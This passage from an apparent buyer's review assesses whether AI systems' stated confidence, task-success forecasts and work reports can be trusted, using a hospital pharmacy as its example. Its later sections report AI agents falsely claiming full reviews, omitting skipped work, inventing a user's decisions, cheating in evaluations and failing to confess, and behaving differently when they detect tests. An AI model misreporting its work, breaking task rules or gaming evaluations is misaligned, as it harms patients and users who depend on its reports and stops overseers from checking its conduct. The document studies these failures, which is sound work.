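The confidence stated by some small models gives almost no information about whether their answers are right. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, put 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, they stated confidence of 95% or more on 91.7% of the answers that Cacioli could score, and two of them never went below 50%. Recalibration can't fix this, because right and wrong answers with the same stated confidence would still have the same confidence as each other afterwards. This matters to buyers because small models are cheap and can run on a hospital's own computers, which may be attractive when the data are confidential.

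### The newest models

Few published results cover the latest models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both got 97.1% right on a quiz about reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, almost exactly matching its accuracy, while Claude Fable 5's averaged 89.3%, which was too low. On a harder test with folders of financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered every question that needed two linked look-ups, but only two-thirds of those that needed five. Sánchez reports that the models' stated confidence on this test was the same whether their answers were right or wrong. Sánchez works for a company and is developing this kind of audit further. A review of the automatic grader also found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how it marked answers.

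*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested models on identifying which answer a teenager had written. The correlation between stated confidence and being right was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues found in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) that a version of GPT-5.6 did better at forecasting which open mathematical conjectures it could settle, with an AUROC of 0.714.

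None of these studies covers the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families. A buyer considering a product built on one of these models can't assume that the model is as well calibrated as its predecessor, because calibration has worsened from one Gemini release to another.

### Where the number comes from

A model might assess its answer only when asked for a confidence rating, or it might already have done so by the end of the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence, mainly from Google's Gemma 3 27B, that the assessment has already happened by the end of the answer.

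In one experiment, researchers took the model's activations at the line break just after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the line break after a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The opposite swap raised it. In another experiment, blocking the model's attention to the question and answer while it produced the rating made little difference. Blocking its attention to the line break changed the rating about twice as often. The model therefore seems to form an assessment as it finishes the answer, store it at the line break and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

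This is the kind of evidence that Šekrst's causation condition calls for, because an internal state helps produce the report. The state is also more than a copy of the word probabilities, which explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But an internal cause doesn't make a report accurate. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the average word probabilities of the answer.

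Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for an internal signal of accuracy, separate from stated confidence, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model got it right, then tried to predict that rate from the model's activations. In one model, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual rate. They also found a pattern of activations that predicted the confidence the model would state. This pattern was almost unrelated to the one that predicted accuracy, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When a model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same response, the patterns for high confidence and high accuracy pointed in opposite directions, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Using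 the internal accuracy signal to adjust the stated confidence reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

Some researchers conclude that models have information about whether their answers are correct but fail to express it. Other studies suggest that this hidden information is less useful than that conclusion implies. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal activations to an error detector that already used the model's output raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over simple features of the prompt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations from early in the reasoning add little to predictions across questions once the predictor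 accounts for each question's difficulty, though they can still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

Much of the internal signal may therefore come from the system recognising hard types of question. That would still be useful to the hospital, but its pharmacists could get some of the same information by recording which types of question the system gets wrong.

### Word probabilities and repeated answers

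If the supplier makes word probabilities available, the hospital could also use them as a measure of confidence that doesn't rely on the system's statement. They are easy to use, but the evidence on whether they beat stated confidence is mixed. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated, and Michael and colleagues found it slightly better for the three models they could compare. Word probabilities sometimes discriminate better between right and wrong answers, as they did for Gemma. They also become misleading when a model reasons in writing. If it has already written "therefore the answer is C", the probability of "C" on the next line will be close to 100% however poor the reasoning was.

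Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten repeated answers from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, against 0.701 for a measure based on word probabilities and 0.554 for stated confidence. However, the measure behind the 0.999 counts how many of the ten answers were correct rather than how many agreed, so it requires the answer key. The result shows that the model nearly always gets a given question right or nearly always gets it wrong. A pharmacist with a new question has no key and can see only whether the answers agree.

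Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested a form of agreement that a user could apply, using three openly available reasoning models and 17 subjects. Their combined measure is the average of the share of answers that match the most common one and the mean confidence stated with those matching answers. The table gives AUROC for three of the areas they tested.

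| Measure | Mathematics | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over eight answers | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Agreement among eight answers | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Combined measure, two answers | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Asking a model twice and combining its stated confidence with the agreement between its answers usually worked better than asking eight times and using either measure alone. The exception was law, where agreement among eight answers worked slightly better. The two measures complement each other because they fail in different ways, but both fail when a model has learned something false and confidently repeats it every time.

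### Changes in wording, scale and questions

The way a model is asked for its confidence also affects the result. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values on the usual percentage scale, and that each model's three most frequent numbers made up at least 78% of its responses. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. On a scale from 0 to 20, every model's stated confidence was slightly better at separating right from wrong answers. On a scale from 60 to 100, stated confidence still clustered near the top.

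Changing the prompt can do more damage than that. When Cacioli replaced the request for a percentage in the trivia study with a request to choose one of ten categories "with no reasoning or explanation", accuracy fell from at least 59% to below 5% in five of the seven models. Most of those five no longer answered the trivia questions properly. The hospital should therefore test the exact prompt that its software will send, and test again if the supplier changes it.

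Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration varied considerably between tests. It tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, where its ECE was 0.086. On Dai and Wang's mixture of general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions, its ECE was 0.15. On Sánchez's charts, its stated confidence averaged 97.8%, but it got 84.3% right. On the teenager task, its confidence and accuracy were slightly negatively related. Both the questions and the prompts differed, so these results don't isolate the cause, but a buyer who had seen only one of them could not have predicted the others well.

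Training a model to be calibrated doesn't necessarily make its confidence match its accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a model whose training rewarded accurate confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Calibration can fail in this way even if the system behaves exactly as it did in the test, because calibration is an average over a particular mixture of cases. Suppose that when the hospital's system marks an answer "99%", it is right 99.5% of the time on routine questions and 94.5% on unusual ones. If nine in ten of the test questions with this mark are routine, the overall rate is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 94.5% = 99%, and the system passes as perfectly calibrated at that level. On the night shift, half the questions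 with this mark are unusual, and the rate falls to 97%.

Only 97% of these answers are correct, which is below the pharmacist's 98% threshold, so she should check them, but her screen still shows "99%". Testing on a random sample of all the hospital's questions would not reveal the problem if night-shift questions were a small part of the sample. The testers would have to know beforehand that the night shift was different and score it separately.

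## Can a system forecast whether it will succeed at a whole task?

When the hospital leaves forty prescriptions for the system to check overnight, it needs to know whether the system will do the whole job correctly, which is what a success forecast predicts. If the system's forecasts were accurate, the night manager could use them to decide which jobs to hand over, and the purchasing committee could average them to estimate how much of the hospital's work the product would do correctly.

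Forecasting success at a whole task is harder than giving confidence in one answer. Kadavath and colleagues had models predict whether they knew something, but a system that forecasts a whole task also has to predict what steps it will take, what it will find in the records, and whether it will notice its own mistakes. Multiplying the chances of success at each step doesn't solve this, because a system can fix an early error later or carry one misunderstanding through all forty prescriptions.

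Most of the research uses programming tasks, because automated tests can show whether the work succeeded.

### Coding tasks, contracts and tool calls

Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast whether they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the same tasks. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task in its reasoning before giving a forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't, as measured by AUROC. Larger and newer models were not generally better at this. The Claude family was an exception, with less overconfidence and an AUROC that tended to rise among its more capable models.

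The researchers then offered a model nine contracts, one after another, in each of 512 sequences. Each contract was a programming task that the model could accept or decline. If it accepted, it earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. The model could see the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. On average, accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing, while accepting only the tasks it would solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

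By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of those offered. Its AUROC didn't rise, but its profits did, because it made better use of its existing ability to tell which tasks it was likely to solve. For example, if a model can solve 65% of the tasks in the half to which it gives higher confidence, accepting only those earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 15 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate and earned about nothing. Every model still forecast a success rate above 50% after failing half the time.

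The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, so their poor decisions came mainly from over-optimistic forecasts. This is mildly encouraging for the hospital, which can use test results to set its own threshold for handing over a job, without waiting for the system's forecasts to become less optimistic.

Barkan and colleagues tested longer tasks using 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues in open-source software. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command, and gave a new forecast after each one. For most models, the forecasts didn't improve as the model became familiar with the task, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident. The forecast made after the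 work distinguished successes from failures significantly better than the one made after the first step in only four of the ten models.

In the early steps, the Sonnet models' forecasts became better at distinguishing tasks the models would complete from tasks they would fail, but later the forecasts became worse at this than they had been at the start. The models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. If the hospital's system behaved like this, a manager would learn very little from seeing its forecast rise during the night.

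### Before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to about four files on average. A separate copy of the model doing the work forecast whether it would succeed. Before the work, this copy could read the task and the existing code. During the work, it read the record of what the working copy had done so far, and afterwards it inspected the finished changes (the patch). It could not see the test results. The experiment therefore measures how well a model judges work by another copy of itself, and the working copy may have given different forecasts.

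The table gives the average forecast at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of the way through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
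| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Forecasts made after the work were two to three and a half times the true success rates. Models favoring their own work doesn't explain this. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively, and both overestimated both sets.

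Forecasts fell during the work, and by the three-quarter mark Claude's average forecast was below its true success rate. Its confidence had fallen by 46 points on the tasks it went on to complete and by 38 points on those it failed, so the drop was, if anything, slightly misleading about which tasks it would fail.

For all three models, the forecast made before the work distinguished successes from failures better than the one made after it, although the later forecast drew on more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a finished patch shifts attention from how hard the task is to how plausible the code looks. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the work, the forecasting copy gave a 45% chance of success because the task depended on the exact name of an obscure setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

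The evidence for this pattern is weak. Each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide. GPT's AUROC interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. These intervals overlap, as do Claude's. All three differences point in the same direction, but three independent differences would do so one time in four if each direction were equally likely.

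### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told the copy to look for faults in the patch before giving its forecast, which lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points. One failed patch added a book identifier to the list of fields that a library website fetches. The ordinary reviewer thought the one-line change looked right and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for faults noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of the results, and gave it 25%. Across all three models, the share of failed tasks with a forecast of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. This check raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

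A reviewer can lower its forecast because it has found real faults or because it has become more pessimistic in general. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so it mostly became more pessimistic. Gemini's fell by 5 points on successful patches and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. The larger drops on failed patches suggest that the prompt helped these two models find faults, but the difference was not statistically significant for either. A hospital that wants to use such a prompt should make the same comparison on jobs whose outcomes it knows.

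For GPT, the bug-finding prompt reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, while recalibration with a simple rule fitted to the outcomes reduced it to 0.01. But recalibration left the AUROC at 0.58. If the hospital's acceptance test required only good calibration, a product could pass and still give the night manager almost no help in choosing which jobs to check.

### Agreement among models

Asking several models for a forecast may not solve the committee's problem. If any forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment made the same prediction before the work on 87% of the tasks. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so agreement nearly always meant that all three expected success.

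Agreement among forecasters is strong evidence only when they make different mistakes. If three forecasters were each right 70% of the time, both on tasks that succeeded and on tasks that failed, and their errors were independent, they would be right in about 93% of the cases where they all agreed. These three models were all too optimistic, so the second and third forecasts added little to the first.

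With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in only 38% of those cases. That is an improvement, but the prompt may not account for all of it, because these forecasts came after the work.

### Do later forecasts help?

Forecasts made at the end have done better on other kinds of task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models difficult research questions, many of which required long web searches. Each model stated its own confidence at every step as it worked. At the last step, this confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities averaged more than 0.60.

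Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' frequent changes of direction. On one set of search questions, 87% of runs included at least one abandoned line of search, and the average run had 8.5 changes of direction. A model's confidence in a line of search that it later drops has little bearing on its final answer. The researchers therefore recommend letting the model finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again.

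I suspect final confidence works better here than on code because a search leaves clearer evidence of whether it succeeded. It often ends with a page that confirms the answer, or with no such page, and the model can take this into account. A patch that fails the tests may look just like one that passes. But the two studies also differ in their models and in who makes the forecast, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

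The models in both programming studies are now old. Barkan and colleagues' newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Kaddour and colleagues' were only slightly newer. The size of the overconfidence they found is unlikely to apply to current systems, because a system that completes 90% of its tasks can't overestimate its success rate by more than 10 points. This overestimate can shrink as systems improve, even if they get no better at telling which tasks they will fail, so a buyer should also look at that ability, called discrimination.

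*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, on 100 simulated household tasks. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or made the model drop what it was holding. Each model forecast which of the task's requirements it would meet and gave the probability that its list was exactly right. Before starting, the models generally expected to meet nearly all the requirements. Their forecasts became more realistic as the work went on, and all eight judged the outcome more accurately at the end than at the beginning. After the work, they were still too optimistic on average, with calibration errors between 0.09 and 0.35.

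The AUROC of the models' confidence ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 before they did the work and from 0.69 to 0.86 afterward. It rose for five models and fell for three. Seeing the result made the models' judgements more accurate but did not reliably make their confidence more informative.

Some of the optimism came from mistakes about what had just happened. In one run, a piece of bread fell to the floor, and the model inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread. False reports of progress like this tended to raise the models' confidence in their forecasts for the whole task.

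### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A forecast can separate successes from failures by identifying hard tasks, attempts that are going badly, or both. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) separated these two abilities. Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter model on household tasks in a text-based simulation, rewarding it when its confidence at each step matched the eventual outcome. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model completed as many tasks as before.

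Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The trained model could identify from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to distinguish a failing attempt from a successful one. In a related experiment on recorded runs, a predictor that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the output did at least as well as the trained model's confidence in two of three environments.

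A forecast that identifies hard tasks would help the hospital's manager decide in the evening which jobs to give to a pharmacist, but it would not warn her that a routine job had gone wrong at 3 a.m. The testers can find out which kind they have by running the same job several times and checking whether the forecasts are lower on the runs that fail. They should also check whether the forecast does better than a simple rule, such as sending the longest jobs to a person.

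### Ratings of effort and ability

Asking a model to rate its effort and ability may be more informative than asking it for a probability. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested models on 38 kinds of task and found that these ratings, given after answering, usually predicted errors better than the models' confidence did. Higher effort ratings were associated with wrong answers. Using the best rating for each model raised AUROC by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. That figure somewhat overstates the gain, because the researchers identified the best rating from the same results, whereas a hospital would have to choose one in advance.

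Effort ratings were most useful for problems that need reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings did better on questions that mainly require recalling facts. Looking up a known drug interaction is closer to recall, so the hospital might gain little from asking about effort. Averaging all the ratings worked worse than using confidence alone.

In another test, the models could decline a question before attempting it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 28% of the questions correctly when it had to attempt them all. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 32%, or 42% if it first considered its confidence, effort and ability. The same procedure raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy only from 52.4% to 53.2%. These tests consisted largely of single questions and short problems, so they don't show that effort ratings would predict the outcome of an overnight job.

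### General claims of competence

A claim such as "I have a strong knowledge of drug interactions" is a forecast about a whole field. Blandfort and Pawar tested such claims with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They asked models to predict their accuracy in each subject and compared the predictions with the models' scores. Across subjects, the correlation was only 0.06. The average score of other models was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.83. A buyer who wants to know where a product is likely to be weak would therefore learn far more from its rivals' test results than from the product's claims about itself.

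Showing the models the exact questions raised the correlation to 0.43, but their predictions for AI agents in general again did almost as well (0.40). This doesn't prove that the models lack self-knowledge, because they mostly found the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation in scores was specific to a particular model. The models did predict higher scores for themselves than for AI agents in general.

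*LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such claims were from the truth for 18 models on 20 of the same exam's subjects. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, overestimated its accuracy by 25 percentage points on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 93% of the questions right but underestimated its accuracy by 68 points. GPT-5.5 underestimated its accuracy by only 6 points overall, but its estimates for individual subjects were off by an average of 14 points. On a word-sorting task from a separate set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated that it would get 80% right and scored zero. That task had only 15 questions, and the automatic scorer looked for matching text, so the format of the answers may have contributed to the zero.

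The errors vary too much for a buyer to correct them by subtracting a fixed amount from every claim. A deduction that corrected Qwen's estimate would make DeepSeek's even less accurate.

All 18 models reported their accuracy correctly when Yin and colleagues gave them the measured figures. A maker could likewise put test results into the system's instructions, and the system might then describe its abilities quite accurately. But the hospital would do better to ask the maker for those results, and to ask which version of the system they cover and which questions the testers used.

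## Are a system's reports of what it has done true?

A success forecast requires the system to judge whether its work is correct, which it may be unable to do. A completion report should be easier to get right, because it describes actions the system has already taken. When the hospital's system writes "All forty prescriptions checked", its log should show which prescriptions it opened and what it looked up for each one.

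Completion reports matter to acceptance because people often rely on them instead of checking. If the committee has the system test itself and accepts its report that "all tests pass", the system has replaced the two pharmacists who were supposed to judge it. A night manager who releases forty prescriptions because the system reported them as checked is also relying on the system to judge its own work.

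Such a report can mislead even when the tests passed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that sent out a repair and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The agent had run a real health check, but on the old version, and the repaired one had not yet started. In another case from the paper, an agent tested a plugin against a simulated client and assured the user that the real program would start without hanging. The program hung on the next attempt. A report that "all tests pass" is therefore not enough, because a tester also needs to know which version the tests covered and under what conditions they ran.

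### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built a benchmark called OverclaimBench to measure how often agents misreport the extent of their work. Each of its five jobs requires reviewing a collection of files. In one, the agent audits the security of a billing service, and in another it checks a set of mathematical proofs. The researchers didn't break any tools or withhold any files, and each collection was small enough to fit in every model's working memory. The instructions asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review.

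Twelve models each did every job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three jobs. This left 1,140 runs. The researchers compared each final report with the record of the agent's actions. They counted a file as opened if the agent, or any helper agent it started, saw at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs.

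Another model then sorted the reports from these incomplete runs into three groups. The table shows the results for six of the twelve models.

| | Incomplete runs | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
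| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a full review or doesn't mention that files were skipped. Of the incomplete runs, 80.4% produced a misleading report. Only the false claims meet their stricter definition of overclaiming. A buyer should care about both false claims and omissions. Grok 4.6, for example, rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention that it had skipped files.

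These figures also show that a claim of full review was more likely to be false than true. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a full review in 409. Even if they had claimed a full review in all 366 complete runs, only 47% of such claims would have been true. Before reading the report, a buyer would have put the chance that the agent had opened every file at 32%, and the claim could raise that chance to 47% at most.

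The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each collection. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. But in 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent saw fewer than half of the lines. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find, but their reports at least gave the reader a reason to look again.

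Many products now divide long jobs among several agents. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required or forbade helper agents. Helpers increased the share of runs in which every file was opened. But when a review with helpers was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher than without helpers.

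It is useful to separate two things that a buyer might measure:

share of jobs with a hidden failure = share of jobs that fail × share of failures that the report hides

The rate of hidden failures is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the system hides. In OverclaimBench, this is 67.9% × 80.4%, or about 55% of all runs. Suppose one product fails on 2% of the hospital's overnight jobs and hides 80% of its failures, while another fails on 20% and hides 5%. The first has a hidden failure in 1.6% of jobs and the second in 1%. The second product would give the pharmacists much more work to redo, but fewer errors would reach patients unnoticed.

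### Real coding sessions

Studies of real use have found much lower rates of serious misreporting. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. A language model judged each session for "overselling", meaning leaving the user with a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports.

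Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the 4,788 sessions in the public collection and 0.1% of the 3,627 sessions at Transluce, or about 1% of the two together. The headline figure of around 2% describes only the public collection. The same judge applied the same definition to both sets, so the difference in rates must come from the users, the models or the tasks.

The definition of "severe" explains much of the gap between these results and OverclaimBench. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts a case as severe only if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live. Its judge had to answer no when the evidence was unclear, and to excuse an agent that seemed to believe what it wrote. One agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not see the page, which was behind a login. The judge counted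 this as overselling but not as severe. In a severe case, a broken tool returned sixteen blank answers to questions for the user, and the agent made up the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow.

The measured rate of false reports depends heavily on the definition. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* used the same public collection, took one report from each of a random sample of sessions, and counted any claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Of the 435 reports, 37.2% contained at least one such claim. That is about twenty times the rate of severe overselling, although both studies covered the same kind of work and users.

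| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading report about files opened | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading report about files opened | All reviews | 54.6% |
| *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* | At least one false or unsupported claim | Sampled work reports | 37.2% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | Public sessions | 1.8% |
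| Zhang | Severe overselling | Transluce's own sessions | 0.1% |

The denominators differ too. The 80.4% covers only runs in which the agent had a gap to report, whereas Zhang's rates cover every session, including those in which nothing went wrong. Omissions are also easier to detect in OverclaimBench, where software compares a list of files with a list of actions. Zhang found them hard to catch in real sessions because the judge had to search the whole transcript for something missing.

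Smyth and colleagues deliberately chose long, thorough reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they warn against applying their rates to all agent work. The hospital can't take much comfort from this warning, since checking forty prescriptions overnight is the same sort of long, repetitive review. The 2% figure wouldn't be reassuring either, because it leaves out ordinary mistakes, and a false "checked" can harm a patient whether or not the system's conduct was flagrant.

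### Reports of rule-breaking

The hospital has told its system to consult only the national drug reference, and wants to find out about any breach by asking the system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, tried this approach in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or doing something its rules forbid. An automated monitor searched the records of five models for attempts to cheat.

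The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat in some runs. The rates, each based on 475 runs, ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute treats these figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. The models sometimes admitted the action but said it was permitted, which AISI says may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI concludes that neither a model's own account nor its reasoning is reliable evidence of whether it has cheated.

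The wording of the question probably affects what a system reports. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its published report on tests of the models, describes a test in which models could find leaked answers. When a follow-up message asked specifically about the leak, the Claude models admitted having seen it in the vast majority of cases. But all of them were less likely to mention the leak in their final explanations if the instructions had called using leaked information "cheating". Mythos 5 failed to report a leak in about 25% of runs even when instructed to report leaks.

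This suggests that the hospital should ask "Which sources did you open for this question?" rather than "Did you break any rules?" The first question needs only a factual answer, which someone can check against the log. The second also requires the system to interpret the rules and, if it broke one, to admit it.

Undetected rule-breaking can also distort test results. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates leading models, estimated the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating runs counted as failures and about ten times as long if they counted as successes. A tester who relied on the model to identify the cheating runs could have greatly overestimated its ability.

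OpenAI has tried to make such admissions more reliable by training a model to confess. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calls this the false-negative rate, but like the hidden-failure rate above, it is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden 22% of its violations. The result is still encouraging, because it shows that a model can report many of its own failures when training rewards it for this. A buyer would also need to know how often the model confesses to things it hasn't done, since staff will soon ignore a system that constantly raises false alarms.

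### Are newer models more honest?

Anthropic's system card gives the strongest evidence of improvement. Anthropic's testers took records of coding work that contained clear failures, such as failing tests or missing features, and asked models to summarise the work as if it were their own. Some requests were neutral, and others began by praising the work. The testers counted a summary as dishonest if it did not mention the failures. According to Digital Applied (2026), which reports the figures from the card's chart, 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

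This is a large fall, and the test was hard in that the testers chose records in which the original model had misled the user. But Anthropic calls it a relatively simple "toy" evaluation, with shorter records than those in which such failures are most likely.

Claude Fable 5 did much worse in OverclaimBench, where 75% of its reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The two results are compatible because they measure how often reports hide different kinds of failure. A failing test leaves an error message that the model only has to repeat, but a skipped file leaves no message, so the model has to compare what it did with what the user asked for. If this explains the difference, training models to report visible errors may do little for the hospital, whose main worry is a prescription that the system never opened.

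Training a model to admit failure may not stop it from making misleading reports. Smyth and colleagues note that after an earlier model, o3, made false claims, OpenAI began training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading.

Progress has not been steady from one release to the next, either. Anthropic's September 2026 card describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed some instructions to assert things it knew to be false. This matters to a buyer because a product's supplier normally writes the standing instructions for its model. The hospital could ask to see these instructions and test the product with them unchanged.

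The newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, raise the further problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were connected to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, the card gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A low rate of dishonesty in the maker's tests may therefore not carry over to the wards, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

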